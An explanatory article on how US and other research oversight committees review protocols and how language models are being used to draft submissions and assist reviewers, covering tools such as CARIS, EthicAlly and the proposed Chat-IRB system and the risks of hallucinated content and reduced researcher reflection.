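# Language models in the drafting and review of research protocols for oversight committees

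## What do research oversight committees decide, and how does a protocol reach them?

Before researchers can begin many experiments on people, animals or engineered organisms, a committee must read and approve a written plan called the protocol. "Oversight committee" is the general term for any body that must give this approval. The protocol sets out the study's aims, procedures, risks and protections. The researcher sends it in with forms, consent documents and attachments, and the whole package is called the submission. Researchers now write some protocols with the help of language models, AI systems that produce text in reply to a prompt, and committees are considering or starting to use the same systems to read them.

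Three kinds of committee oversee research in the United States. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by what each protects. The institutional review board (IRB) protects the rights and welfare of human participants. The institutional biosafety committee (IBC) oversees work with engineered genetic material and protects laboratory staff, the surrounding community and the environment from modified organisms and dangerous biological agents. The institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC) reviews the use of animals in research and teaching. One project can need more than one approval. A gene therapy trial, for example, usually goes to an IRB because it involves patients and to an IBC because those patients receive engineered genetic material.

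### Who sits on the committees

The Common Rule governs research on people when a US federal agency supports the work. It dates from 1991, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other departments and agencies revised it substantially in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Trials of drugs and other products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates follow a separate set of rules, and a trial with federal money can fall under both. The FDA proposed in 2022 to align its rules with the Common Rule but has not finalised the change.

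HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires an IRB to have at least five members of varied backgrounds. At least one member must be mainly concerned with science, and at least one with matters outside science. At least one must have no other tie to the institution and no immediate family member with such a tie. The rule does not bar one person, such as a retired schoolteacher, from filling both the non-scientist's seat and the outsider's. A member with a conflicting interest may supply information but may not otherwise take part in the review, and experts whom the board invites for advice may not vote.

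A quorum is a majority of the members, including a non-scientist, and a study needs the votes of a majority of those present. On a board of five, the minimum size, three members can meet and two of them can approve a study. Many boards are larger, including those at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences (UAMS), which each have well over five members. In UAMS's reading of the rule, given in *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*, one more than half the listed members must be in the room, including a non-scientist, but the chair can be absent. The rule does not require the outside member to attend either.

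The NIH Guidelines, issued by the National Institutes of Health, govern IBCs. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, they cover all research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids at any organisation that receives NIH support for such work, regardless of who funds the project. An IBC needs at least five members. Together they must have experience with the technology and be able to assess its safety, according to NIH's (2014) self-assessment form for IBCs. At least two must come from outside the institution to represent the local community.

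In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines. Comments are open until October 19, and a timeline that NIH (2026) presented in June put the final version in the fall. The draft, in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), keeps the five members and the two outsiders but extends the committee's remit to biohazards in general, including toxins and unmodified agents that cause disease in humans.

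An IACUC must follow the Public Health Service (PHS) Policy when the animal work has PHS funding, such as an NIH grant. The policy requires the committee to have at least five members, including a veterinarian, a scientist experienced in animal research, a non-scientist and a person with no other tie to the institution.

In many other countries, the counterpart to the IRB is called a research ethics committee. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of principles for medical research, calls for such a committee to approve a protocol before the study begins. The main difference is often who runs the committee. IRBs typically belong to a particular institution or research community, as Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues note in *Chat-IRB* (2025), whereas in the United Kingdom national bodies run the committees that review research in the health service.

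### What a committee must find before it approves

The Common Rule gives an IRB seven criteria, and a study must meet all that apply:

- The study minimises risks to participants, through sound design and, where appropriate, through procedures that they would undergo anyway for diagnosis or treatment.
- The risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to participants, if any, and to the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce.
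- The selection of participants is equitable.
- The researchers will seek informed consent from each participant or a legal representative, unless the board has waived it.
- They will document that consent, or the board has waived the documentation.
- Where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring the data to keep participants safe.
- Where appropriate, it protects privacy and the confidentiality of data.

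Applying this list takes two kinds of work. Some questions have an answer that a careful reader can find in the documents: whether the submission contains a consent form, or whether that form gives the same number of blood draws as the protocol. That is checking. The second criterion is the plainest case of judging. An IRB cannot approve research if it finds the risks unreasonable against the anticipated benefits, as UC Davis' *Risks and Benefits of Research* tells its researchers. To reach that finding, members have to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and how much patients or science stand to gain. These are questions of fact, though often uncertain ones that call for expertise. Members then have to decide whether the gain justifies the harm, and the regulation supplies no scale for that. (It does exclude one consideration. The board should not count the possible long-range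 effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy, among the risks.)

Checks and judgments are not always easy to separate. A reviewer can check that a consent form contains every required element, but must also judge whether the explanation is good enough, because a complete form can still leave a frightened patient with the wrong idea of what will happen.

The other two committees face the same mixture of checkable questions and judgments. An IBC must decide whether the proposed containment suits the organism and whether the site's training, facilities, protective equipment and spill plans are adequate. The researcher makes the first risk assessment, and the committee reviews it. An animal protocol must justify the species and number of animals, explain how the researchers will limit pain, and show adherence to the "3Rs": replacing animals with other methods where possible,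 reducing the number used, and refining procedures to lessen suffering. The committee can check whether the number of animals matches the statistical calculation, but it has to judge whether the scientific question is worth using that many.

### The path of a submission

In an invented example, a surgeon with a federal grant wants to compare two doses of an approved painkiller in patients who have just had a knee replaced. She writes a protocol and a consent form that explains the study's purpose, procedures, risks and benefits. She does much of the ethical work at this stage, when she chooses the doses, decides which patients are too frail to take part, and sets the point at which a nurse must intervene. The committee will mostly see what she has written down.

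The submission goes first to the IRB's office, where staff carry out the pre-review, checking it for completeness and consistency before committee members judge the study. The Common Rule requires a board to have sufficient staff and written procedures but leaves the design of this step to the institution. Porsdam Mann and colleagues list problems with submissions from their own experience: missing documents and details, discrepancies, and technical jargon in material meant for participants. In the surgeon's case, the office might notice that the protocol describes six weeks of follow-up while the consent form describes four, and it would then send the papers back.

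The protocol then takes one of three routes. Some research is exempt from most of the rule, such as a survey of adults in which the researcher records answers without any means of identifying the respondents. A few exempt categories still need a limited IRB review, mainly of privacy protections. Expedited review is open to minor changes in approved studies and to types of research on a list that HHS publishes, provided that the risk is minimal. Minimal risk means that the probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort are no greater than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The full board reviews everything else, including the painkiller trial.

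Assigning a protocol to a review category often requires a judgment about risk, and boards differ. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that some protocols go through full-board review while very similar ones count as exempt or expedited. The category determines how many people will read the study. Under the expedited procedure, the chair, or one or more experienced members whom the chair picks, can approve a study without the full board, but only the full board can reject it.

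For a full-board study, an office commonly assigns one or two members to read the submission closely and present it to the others. The board then discusses the trial and votes to approve it, require changes as a condition of approval, or disapprove it. If the board disapproves the study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. Deciding that the higher dose is acceptable only with overnight monitoring of breathing, for example, is a judgment. Once the surgeon has revised the protocol, confirming that the new text includes the monitoring is a check, although somebody still has to decide whether an ambiguous revision meets the condition.

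The board continues to oversee a study after approving it. It must review a full-board study again at least once a year, until only data analysis or follow-up through ordinary care remains. Expedited studies normally need no such continuing review. The surgeon must get approval before she changes anything, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to a participant. The institution must have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems. The board may also send someone to observe the consent process or the research itself, since reading documents can't replace observation.

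Animal protocols follow a similar path. Under Montana State University's *Protocol Review Process*, the researcher must consult the attending veterinarian before submitting, and veterinary and administrative reviewers then have one week to return the protocol for changes. Survival surgery and studies that may affect the safety of personnel typically go to the full committee. For other protocols, every member has two business days to look at the protocol and call for full review. If nobody does, one or more designated members can approve it, return it for changes or send it to the full committee, but again they cannot refuse it. If there are several designated members, they must agree. The committee reviews the protocol annually, and the researcher must submit it afresh every three years.

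IBCs currently have no such short route. The Guidelines do not permit delegated review, in which one member or a subset approves research for the whole committee (NIH, 2026). The August draft would allow it for several classes of lower-risk work, such as research with well-characterised cell lines. If NIH adopts the draft, all three kinds of committee will be able to approve some protocols on a single person's reading.

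### Language models and why they invent facts

A language model is an AI system trained on text that produces text in reply to a prompt. It works by predicting the next token, which is a short word or a piece of one. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a vast body of writing. In use, the model generates a token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the calculation. The output is fluent because the model learned to continue fluent prose, but the process itself does not check the output against facts. For example, many numbers could naturally follow the words "the maximum daily dose is", but perhaps only one is right. The model will probably produce that number if the training text firmly establishes it. Otherwise, it can produce a different number in the same assured tone. It can also produce a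 reference to a study that does not exist, with plausible authors, journal and year. Researchers call such output hallucination.

Developers can reduce the problem through fine-tuning or retrieval. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on specialised text, such as past committee decisions. Retrieval has the model look up passages in chosen documents and base its answer on them. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend both for IRBs. They also expect newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, to make errors easier to catch because a person can inspect the steps. That is probably true of some errors, but the written steps are model output too, and a correctly retrieved passage can still be out of date or wrong for the patients in question.

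### Where a model could enter

Hosseini and colleagues see possible uses for language models in both preparing and reviewing submissions. The table pairs such uses with the steps of an IRB review.

| Step | Main kind of work | Applicant's side | Committee's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Judging: design and protections | Search the literature; draft the protocol and consent form | None |
| Intake and pre-review | Checking | Look for gaps before sending | Flag missing documents and contradictions |
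| Sorting | Checking against categories; judging risk | Suggest a category | Suggest a route |
| Close reading | Both | None | Summarise; list possible ethical problems; find similar past cases |
| Discussion and vote | Judging | None | Compare a proposed decision with earlier ones |
| Requested changes | Mostly checking | Draft replies and revisions | Compare the two versions |
| Monitoring | Both | Draft progress reports | Screen reports for problems |

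A model is easiest to justify for the tasks in the checking rows, because staff can open the two documents and see whether a reported contradiction is real. They have no comparable way to check outputs in the judging rows. Even a summary, which looks like clerical help, requires choosing which risks to mention.

The two columns also interact. Hosseini and colleagues warn that a model-written account of a drug's safety data could omit or play down a risk, which could lead the research team and then the IRB to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the model's draft for the painkiller trial leaves out a known interaction with a common sleeping pill. A pre-review that compares the protocol with the consent form would miss the omission because it is in both documents. Someone would have to know about the interaction already or look it up outside the submission.

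## How are researchers using language models to write their submissions?

Nobody has a reliable count of the protocols written with help from a language model. In Kusterbeck's *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (2025), Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, director of regulatory affairs at the Feinstein Institutes for Medical Research, says that institutions will not know until they require researchers to disclose their use of models. Researchers openly use models for some tasks, such as rewriting consent forms in plain language. Pahlevan-Ibrekic suspects that many also use them, without discussing it, to find ideas and adjust their study designs.

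The tools that universities and hospitals have built for this purpose are easier to study. Some write a first draft, others comment on the researcher's own draft, and at least one only asks questions.

### First drafts

*IRB-draft-generator* (Godwin, Bryant and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for researchers, especially inexperienced ones, who find the detailed IRB application hard to write. The user enters a brief description of the study, the hypothesis, the criteria for including and excluding participants, and the type of design. The tool then searches PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and generates a draft protocol. Its developers suggest it can create substantial portions of an application, but Hosseini and colleagues point out that nobody has independently validated this.

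The surgeon who wants to compare two doses of a painkiller could fill in those four fields in a few minutes. Her answers would not specify how often a nurse should check a patient's breathing at night, or which reading should make the nurse stop the drug. A protocol needs to cover both, so the model will supply a passage like those in other trials of this kind. The passage may well be sensible, but the surgeon has not chosen it, and unless she stops to think about it, nobody has asked whether her ward has the staff to carry it out.

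The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) offers its researchers a similar tool, along with a Research Protocol Draft Assistant that fits information already entered in the university's system into a standard protocol template. This leaves the assistant less content to generate. UAB still warns that the output may be incomplete or inaccurate and tells the study team to check all of it.

A team at the University of Virginia is working with the research protections office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, to build a fine-tuned, open-source chatbot. The university's *Large Language Models for IRB Protocol Generation* asks researchers to donate approved protocols as training material. One weakness of this material is that it includes only approved protocols, so a model trained on it will learn the wording that passed but not the objections that led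 to that wording.

The most detailed results from 2026 concern CARIS, a system that takes a clinician from a research question to a draft paper. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research*, tested it on three studies that used existing datasets to predict an outcome, such as readmission to intensive care. A chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the user to build a research plan, then wrote the IRB document section by section while experts asked for changes. Preparing the plan and the document typically took two to two and a half hours. Each study needed three or four rounds, and the experts made 19 revisions in all. More than three quarters of these concerned the study design, the data analysis or the plan for checking validity. Some removed unnecessary analyses, and others corrected how the draft defined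 an outcome or described the data.

Kim and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet grade the finished documents on 25 items. It found every essential section present and no contradictions between sections. But two of the three documents failed one of the six ethics items because of missing statements on conflicts of interest and regulatory compliance. Two documents also failed two of the five items on whether a non-expert could follow them. These gaps remained after several rounds of expert revision.

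Even these grades are probably generous. When the same team had a model and a person grade the papers that CARIS wrote, the model credited 96% of the checklist items and the person 82%. The studies were also easy cases for a drafting tool because no patient had to undergo any procedure. No committee judged the documents.

Researchers without an institutional tool can turn to custom applications built on ChatGPT, with names such as IRB Guide and IRB Advisor. Kwon and colleagues examined 42 such applications in a preliminary report of a systematic review, which Hosseini and colleagues summarise. Developers had trained only four of them specifically for IRB purposes, one of them on a single approved consent form. Only five of the 42 could describe an IRB's role, the types of research it typically reviews and the standard requirements for informed consent, all of which are basic knowledge for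 a board member. The underlying models have probably improved since, but researchers cannot infer from an application's name that it has any special knowledge.

A draft protocol can be complete and still be bad, as the score sheets in many animal protocols show. A score sheet lists signs of distress, assigns points to each, and sets the totals at which staff must treat the animal or end the experiment for it. Berce (2024), in *Artificial intelligence generated clinical score sheets*, had three chatbots each write five sheets for mice with an induced bowel disease. A sheet earned one point for each of three symptoms, one for severity levels that suited the disease, and one for guidelines on when to intervene. Across its five sheets, GPT-4 scored 21 out of 25, while Google Bard scored 17 and GPT-3.5 only 6.

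Berce's scale rewarded a sheet for having guidelines and did not measure whether the thresholds in them were right, so a score of 21 out of 25 does not show that a draft is usable. GPT-4 gave different severity values and thresholds each time it answered the same prompt, and one of its sheets would have let a mouse deteriorate well beyond what animal welfare allows before anyone had to act. The study covered one disease, one person did the scoring, and all three models are now obsolete, so the totals are weak evidence about current systems. The flaw in the scale still matters because a checklist of required elements has the same flaw when it is used on a consent form or a protocol.

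### A chatbot that only asks questions

Clinicians at Medway NHS Foundation Trust, a hospital organisation in south-east England, wanted to start their own studies, but the trust had too few experts to guide them individually. *The Impact of AI-Driven Chatbot Assistance on Protocol Development and Clinical Research* (Weerasinghe, Olawade and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that prompts researchers at each decision. The trust deliberately avoided automatic drafting, so researchers make the decisions and write the protocol themselves.

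The team first listed the scientific and ethical points that a protocol should cover, using the trust's templates and the questions in the UK's national application system. Research facilitators checked the list, and the team arranged it as a flowchart for each type of study. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 through the free version of ChatGPT. Because of length limits, the team had to split it into three chatbots that a researcher used in sequence. Senior facilitators still reviewed each draft before the trust agreed in principle to sponsor the study.

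Seven users completed a questionnaire and rated the chatbot 8.86 out of 10 on average. In interviews, newcomers said it made research less mysterious, and experienced researchers liked having an interactive template that might save them time. Users mainly complained that the free version cut them off, sometimes for several hours.

Weerasinghe and colleagues wanted to learn whether the chatbot improved the quality, efficiency and accessibility of protocol development. After about two months, they collected opinions from a handful of people who had chosen to use the tool and to answer questions about it. They did not compare the protocols with earlier ones. They report that people other than physicians led nearly a third of the trust's own studies after the launch, but without a comparable figure from before it, the chatbot's contribution is unclear.

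### Consent forms and literature summaries

Rewriting is a comparatively safe use, because the researcher knows the original and can compare the two texts. Northeastern University's *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* (2025) includes prompts for this. With one, the researcher uploads the aims and procedures and asks the model for a three-sentence summary of the aims in lay language and a description of what participants will do, with instructions to flag missing details and not to add procedures. A second prompt is for a recruitment flyer and includes an instruction to avoid persuasive or coercive phrasing.

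Some evidence suggests that language models write more readable consent forms than people do. Hosseini and colleagues cite a comparison with forms written by surgeons, but those forms were for common operations. Research consent forms are harder to write. Patients in the surgeon's study must understand that chance, not their individual needs, will decide which dose they get. Simplifying a sentence can also remove its point. "The medicine may make you sleepy" is easier to read than "the medicine may slow your breathing to a dangerous degree" and would score better on most measures of readability, but it leaves out the danger.

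Summarising the literature is riskier, because the researcher often uses the summary in place of the papers. The IRB Draft Generator and CARIS both search PubMed, so they start from papers that exist, but they may still find the wrong papers or describe them incorrectly. CARIS ranks papers by comparing their titles and abstracts with the planned study, so it could easily miss a side effect that a paper reports only in a table. Hosseini and colleagues warn that abstracts can give a biased picture of a study and that a differently worded prompt may yield different results.

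Such an omission can be fatal. Ellen Roche died in a trial at Johns Hopkins University, and federal investigations found that inadequate review of the literature on the drug's risks contributed to her death. Investigators partly blamed both the researcher and the IRB. As Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge, this happened long before language models. But a quick summary that looks thorough could make the same mistake more likely, because it removes the feeling that there is more to read.

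### Feedback before the committee sees the draft

The IRB office at Appalachian State University in North Carolina launched a proofreading tool in June 2025. According to App State (2025), applicants upload a draft application and, in 15 to 30 seconds, receive comments on major inconsistencies, the clarity of the answers and whether the study might qualify as exempt. App State also reports that over 80% of the applications submitted each year need edits of some kind, which gave the office good reason to want such a tool but doesn't measure its effect. To measure that, the office would have to compare applications that had been through the tool with others that had not, and count spelling mistakes separately from missing safeguards.

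UAB has a tool, IRBY, that reads the application form and all its attachments before submission and is meant to reduce exchanges between researchers and IRB staff. UAB's *Volunteers Needed for User Testing* invited researchers to try another such tool and fill in a survey.

A researcher can get similar help from a general chatbot by uploading the committee's checklist. *How to Harness the Power of GPT for Scientific Research* recommends giving the model a clear criterion for each item. A model told only to confirm that the proposal states the number of participants may accept a number that is too small.

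Northeastern has a prompt for this kind of check too, but the office that wrote it warns that it is especially prone to hallucination. A false alarm wastes the researcher's time and may lead her to add text for a requirement that does not exist. A false all-clear is worse if she then reads her draft less carefully. Uploading the whole package also exposes its contents, and Hosseini and colleagues note that an application may identify a participating institution or tribal community that the published paper would leave out. UAB runs its pre-submission tools on its own systems for this reason.

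EthicAlly goes further than proofreading by reviewing the ethics of a proposal. Grohmann (2025) built it for social scientists, who in parts of Europe have little access to ethics training or to a suitable committee. The applicant selects a field and a country and pastes in the proposal. The software sends these to Claude Sonnet 4 with detailed instructions and returns a report within a minute. The report assesses the proposal against principles that always apply, such as informed consent and confidentiality, and others that apply only to some studies, such as sensitivity to past trauma. It also gives a risk score from 1 to 5 and suggests changes.

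One of Grohmann's examples is a fictionalised version of a real submission. A senior surgeon wants to interview patients on the ward that he runs. The paperwork is in order: patients will sign a consent form and learn that refusing will not affect their care. EthicAlly gave the proposal the highest risk score, because the patients depend on the interviewer for treatment, and recommended that someone else recruit and interview them. A check for missing documents would not have found this. (In a first test on 25 invented proposals, EthicAlly missed the planted problem in only one, though another model had written the proposals.)

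Grohmann, who heads a research ethics committee, keeps the tool out of the committee's decision. The tool advises applicants and does not review clinical research. Each report begins with a statement that it does not replace human review, though Grohmann accepts that some users may still mistake it for an approval.

### What goes wrong in the drafts

Thomas Harter chairs the IRB at Emplify Health-Gundersen, a US health system. He told Kusterbeck that his board had begun to see protocols that did not sound right and did not follow the format its research coordinators normally use. Members concluded that a language model had written them, though a new coordinator or a template from another hospital could produce the same oddities. The board has since added questions about AI to its application form. Harter also worries about what he calls phantom research, or references to papers that do not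 exist.

An invented reference is the easiest of these errors to catch, because anyone can look it up. Finding one is also a warning that the claim it supported may have no basis. Wrong safety data is harder to spot. A draft can cite a real paper on the right drug and still give the wrong maximum dose, and a reviewer would have to open the paper to notice. Fewer people can check a protocol than a journal article. Hosseini and colleagues stress that protocols are generally not published, so an error that the committee misses may go unnoticed until someone is hurt.

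A draft can also describe the drug correctly but get details of the study wrong. The surgeon's model might write that an independent pharmacist will prepare the doses, because many trials work that way, even though her hospital has no such pharmacist at weekends. Once the board approves the protocol, she has to follow it. If she has not read the paragraph on the pharmacist closely, she could breach the protocol on the first weekend, and her patients would lack a protection that the board thought they had. Biosafety plans are particularly prone to this kind of error, because a plan that suits one institution may be completely inappropriate at another.

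These errors are more dangerous because of a habit Harter describes. The investigator does not worry much about the ethics or merit of the study because catching errors is the IRB's job, while the IRB relies on the investigator to make sure the study is scientifically sound. This was true before language models, but the investigator had at least written the text or worked with someone who had. Now there may be passages that nobody has thought through. If the draft omits the sleeping-pill interaction, the surgeon may assume that a doctor on the board would have noticed, while the doctor may assume that the surgeon searched the literature.

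### Writing as a way of planning

Hosseini and colleagues object to researchers having a model write their applications, even when the draft contains no errors. They argue that an application should reflect the team's own ethical planning, and that handing the writing to a model allows researchers to know less about the ethics of their work.

The painkiller trial shows how this could happen. If the surgeon has to fill in an empty box about when the team will stop the drug, she has to decide. She may call the anaesthetist, learn that one nurse covers the whole ward at night, and lower the higher dose. If the box already contains a reasonable paragraph, she can accept it in ten seconds and never make the call. Even if the wording ended up the same, she would be less prepared for a patient with a problem the protocol doesn't cover than if she had worked out the answer herself.

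Much protocol writing never involved such thought, which partly answers this argument. Hosseini and colleagues concede that institutions already lean on checklists and off-the-shelf toolkits, whose users may not grasp the reasoning behind them. They expect models to make this worse, which is plausible but only a prediction. The surgeon loses little if a model writes the standard paragraph on data storage. Their argument is strongest for passages that record a choice, such as the doses, the exclusions and the stopping rule.

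A model can also be used to provoke thought, as the Medway chatbot was. *Reflection and Experimental Rigor Are Our AiMS*, which presents a framework for planning experiments, gives a sample prompt with the same purpose. In it, the model must guide the researcher through a worksheet by asking questions and must not complete the table. Another of its prompts has the model expand a worksheet only after the researcher has filled it in. A researcher might also learn something from EthicAlly's report on the ward interviews that a blank form would not have taught him.

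The evidence on either side is thin. Many of Medway's newer researchers felt that they could apply what they had learned to later projects, but that is their own impression. The experts who used CARIS clearly thought about their study designs, since they kept correcting them, yet they still let the missing ethics statements through. A fairly simple direct test would be to have some researchers draft with a model and others without, then take the documents away and ask each what could go wrong in the study and what they would do about it. Hosseini and colleagues list the effect on researchers' understanding among the questions that policymakers still need to consider. In the meantime, it is probably safer for researchers to write the passages on risk first and then have the model criticise them. This is compatible with Northeastern's advice to keep risk assessment human and, if researchers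 lack the expertise, to find a person who has it.

### Fluent text as a sign of competence

A committee also reads a protocol as evidence about the people behind it. Harter says that his board has to start by assuming the investigator is capable and knows the subject. Members cannot watch investigators at work, so they have treated good writing as one sign of competence. A researcher who could not explain the dosing schedule clearly often did not understand it, but a language model can now write a clear explanation for anyone, including a researcher who does not understand the schedule.

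Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose 90% of well-prepared teams and 30% of badly prepared ones used to write clear protocols, making a well-prepared team three times as likely to write one. If models raise those shares to 95% and 85%, a well-prepared team is only about 1.1 times as likely to do so, and the board learns almost nothing about a team's preparation from clear prose. The loss is most serious in biosafety, where the researcher makes the first risk assessment. Hosseini and colleagues warn that a novice can now draft an application to modify a microorganism without the experience to judge whether the result would endanger anyone.

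Judging investigators by their prose was never fair, however, because it favoured native speakers and people who could get help from a professional writer. At Harter's institution, research coordinators submit protocols in the house format, so the board may always have learned as much from the writing about the coordinators as about the investigator. Nurses with good ideas but no practice in writing protocols looked less competent than they were, and Medway built its chatbot partly for people like them.

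Harter's board could still pick out the suspect protocols by their unusual format, but this clue is unlikely to last because UAB's assistant already writes into a standard template. Feedback tools weaken another clue, because an applicant can revise until the warnings stop. Grohmann discusses the risk that applicants will game a review by avoiding words that trigger a flag, and reports that EthicAlly detected deliberate concealment in its early tests. But an honest applicant who accepts every suggestion without understanding it has concealed nothing. Her protocol will contain the right safeguards, and the board will not be able to tell from the text whether she could apply them.

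The board has other evidence, including the investigator's training and past studies. It could also invite her to the meeting and ask her to explain, without the document in front of her, why she set the stopping rule where she did. That would be a better test than her prose ever was, but it would take up the board's time, and expedited reviews have no meeting.

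## How can a language model assist the people who review a submission?

Joel Seah of the National University of Singapore told Kusterbeck that many IRBs have too few staff for the research they oversee, and that some US offices consist of one person. Seah helped to design Chat-IRB, the most complete published plan for committees to use a language model. It was only a design when Porsdam Mann and colleagues published it in August 2025, and they called for pilot studies to find out whether it would work.

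The plan addresses poor access to past decisions as well as delay. Boards often lack a searchable record of their own decisions. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that this slows reviews and adds to the differences in how boards interpret the rules.

### How an office would build Chat-IRB

The office would first collect its past submissions, with their consent forms and advertisements, along with the board's questions to researchers, decision letters and minutes. It would add local policies, the law and published work on research ethics. Someone would then have to screen all this for quality, bias and confidential content. The collection would include the board's objections, unlike the approved protocols that the University of Virginia is gathering for its drafting tool.

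Next, the office would choose a model. Commercial models such as Claude or GPT usually run on computers outside the institution, while a smaller open-source model can run on the institution's own servers. The choice also depends on how well the model performs, whether the office can fine-tune it and connect it to a retrieval system, and what the institution's AI policy permits.

Fine-tuning would take place in two stages, first on general material, such as regulations, good practice and the research literature, and then on the board's own policies and decisions. Both stages can continue the next-token training that produced the original model. For example, if the board has often written to lecturers telling them to have a colleague recruit their students, a model trained on those letters is more likely to produce the same request when a new protocol involves a lecturer's students. Boards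 could presumably share a first-stage model and carry out only the second stage themselves.

Fine-tuning doesn't give staff a document they can open, so the design adds retrieval. Software divides the policies and past decisions into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. It then turns the question into an embedding and looks for the passages with the most similar embeddings. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is close to 1 when the passages are closely related. The software adds the best matches to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. When a policy changes, staff can replace the document at once, but the model's answers may still reflect the old policy it was trained on until someone retrains it.

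In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues (2026) apply retrieval to a narrower task, reading consent forms for what they permit researchers to do with trial data later. Retrieval suits this task because the relevant sentence, if there is one, is in the form. Finding a useful precedent is harder. If a lecturer wants to enrol her own students in a sleep study, a search might return other sleep studies and miss a decision about a football coach who wanted to enrol his own players, which raises the same ethical problem.

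Before using the system on live submissions, the office would test its accuracy on set tasks. Staff, members and lawyers would also judge whether its output was useful, fair and well reasoned. Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest comparing its recommendations with the board's earlier decisions on similar cases. The office would need to keep those cases out of the training material, or the model might reproduce decisions it had seen. Even then, agreement would not show that the model was right, because it might have learned the board's errors.

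After launch, the office would audit the system by comparing its advice with the board's final decisions. It would count how often reviewers departed from the advice and record why. The office would then use their corrections for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. However, members may have read the model's advice before deciding, and if they accepted a bad recommendation, the office would count it as a success. The office could get a cleaner comparison by withholding the advice for a random sample of protocols until the board had voted.

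### One protocol through the four uses

In an invented example, a psychology lecturer wants to study how short sleep affects memory. Forty of her own students will sleep four hours a night in a laboratory and take a test each morning. The protocol describes five nights, but the consent form describes only three. She plans to recruit in her lectures and offer course credit, and she has asked for expedited review. The submission contains nothing about how the tired students will get home.

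Chat-IRB's first proposed use is screening, in which the model would look for missing information and possible ethical concerns, then propose a review category. It should flag that the two documents give different numbers of nights. Staff could confirm this in a minute by opening both, but only the lecturer can say which number is right.

An office can make screening more predictable by asking the same questions of every submission. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* (2025) describes a test of this approach. Three models answered 32 standard queries, which reflected the standards of the UK's Health Research Authority, about participant information sheets from six clinical trials. A standard question about the number of nights would catch the lecturer's mistake. The journey home is easier to miss, because somebody has to think of an exhausted student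 driving. Hosseini and colleagues warn that bias could increase if applicants and committees use models from the same developer. If the lecturer's model left out the journey when drafting the protocol, a similar model might well miss the omission when screening it.

Proposing a review category involves a judgment about risk. "Expedited" implies that sleeping four hours a night for five nights carries no more risk than daily life. A model could support that claim by citing how often students sleep badly, but a student at home can go to bed early the next day. If the office accepts the suggested category, one experienced member may approve the study alone.

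The second use is a preliminary report, which would summarise the study and its main ethical considerations, list relevant precedents and guidelines, and offer a tentative assessment of risks and benefits. A member can easily check the number of participants or open a precedent. Checking the summary for omissions takes much longer, because she has to read the full protocol, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. For example, "Forty healthy adults will sleep four hours a night" would be accurate, but it leaves out that the lecturer marks their work and that some may not feel free to refuse her.

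The risk assessment frames the decision even more directly. A line such as "the risks are low and reasonable in relation to the expected knowledge" is a draft of the finding the board itself has to make. Members can reject it, but they would start from the model's conclusion. A more cautious report would give page references for the facts, list the questions the submission leaves open, and omit the assessment.

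The third use is the consistency check. Suppose the board is inclined to let the lecturer recruit in class as long as students can earn the credit another way. Chat-IRB would compare this proposed decision with earlier ones and might find that the board had required a colleague to do the recruiting in a similar study two years before. It would then prompt the board to justify the difference or reconsider. Members can confirm the requirement in the old letter, but they have to judge whether the two cases are alike. For example, the earlier course may have been compulsory, while this one is optional.

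The same function could compare the submission with the protocol a funder approved. If the grant application describes three nights, the lecturer probably lengthened the study later and forgot to update the consent form. People find this comparison tedious, but they can easily verify a difference once a model has flagged it, so this is among the most useful things Chat-IRB could do.

The fourth use is answering members' questions during deliberation. The model would search local documents and the internet and return a report with references. One member might ask how long people's reactions stay slow after five short nights. That question has a factual answer, but nobody can properly read the cited papers during a meeting. Another might ask whether course credit puts undue pressure on the students, and a model that answered would be making part of the board's decision for it.

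Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend telling the model to always find support in the retrieved documents, which should make its answers easier to trace. They also recommend a low temperature, which makes the choice of each token less random and should make answers easier to repeat. Neither measure helps the model decide how much pressure on a student is too much.

In an interview with SPIRIT, an educational newsletter, Seah counts screening and summaries among the "mundane" uses. He treats the consistency check and support during deliberation as more substantive, because they can influence the board's ethical judgments. The sleep study suggests that summaries are at least partly substantive too. If the summary omits the lecturer's power over her students, members who rely on it may never discuss that power.

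Hosseini and colleagues suggest using a model to look for inconsistent decisions and overlooked issues after people have finished their review. They also suggest that once a person has found a study eligible for expedited review, a model could check that the submission contains everything needed to support that finding. In the lecturer's case, members would discuss recruitment before seeing the model's view of it. This order saves less time, because the members still have to read the submission themselves, but it makes them less likely to adopt the model's view without forming their own.

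### Biosafety and animal protocols

An IBC needs to know about the laboratory and its staff as well as the experiment. Suppose two laboratories submit identical plans for working with a modified virus. One has an experienced technician and a well-maintained safety cabinet. The other has a new student and a cabinet that has not been tested recently. The committee might approve the first and refuse the second. A model can check that each submission describes training, protective equipment and a response to spills, but it cannot determine from the description whether the student knows what to do.

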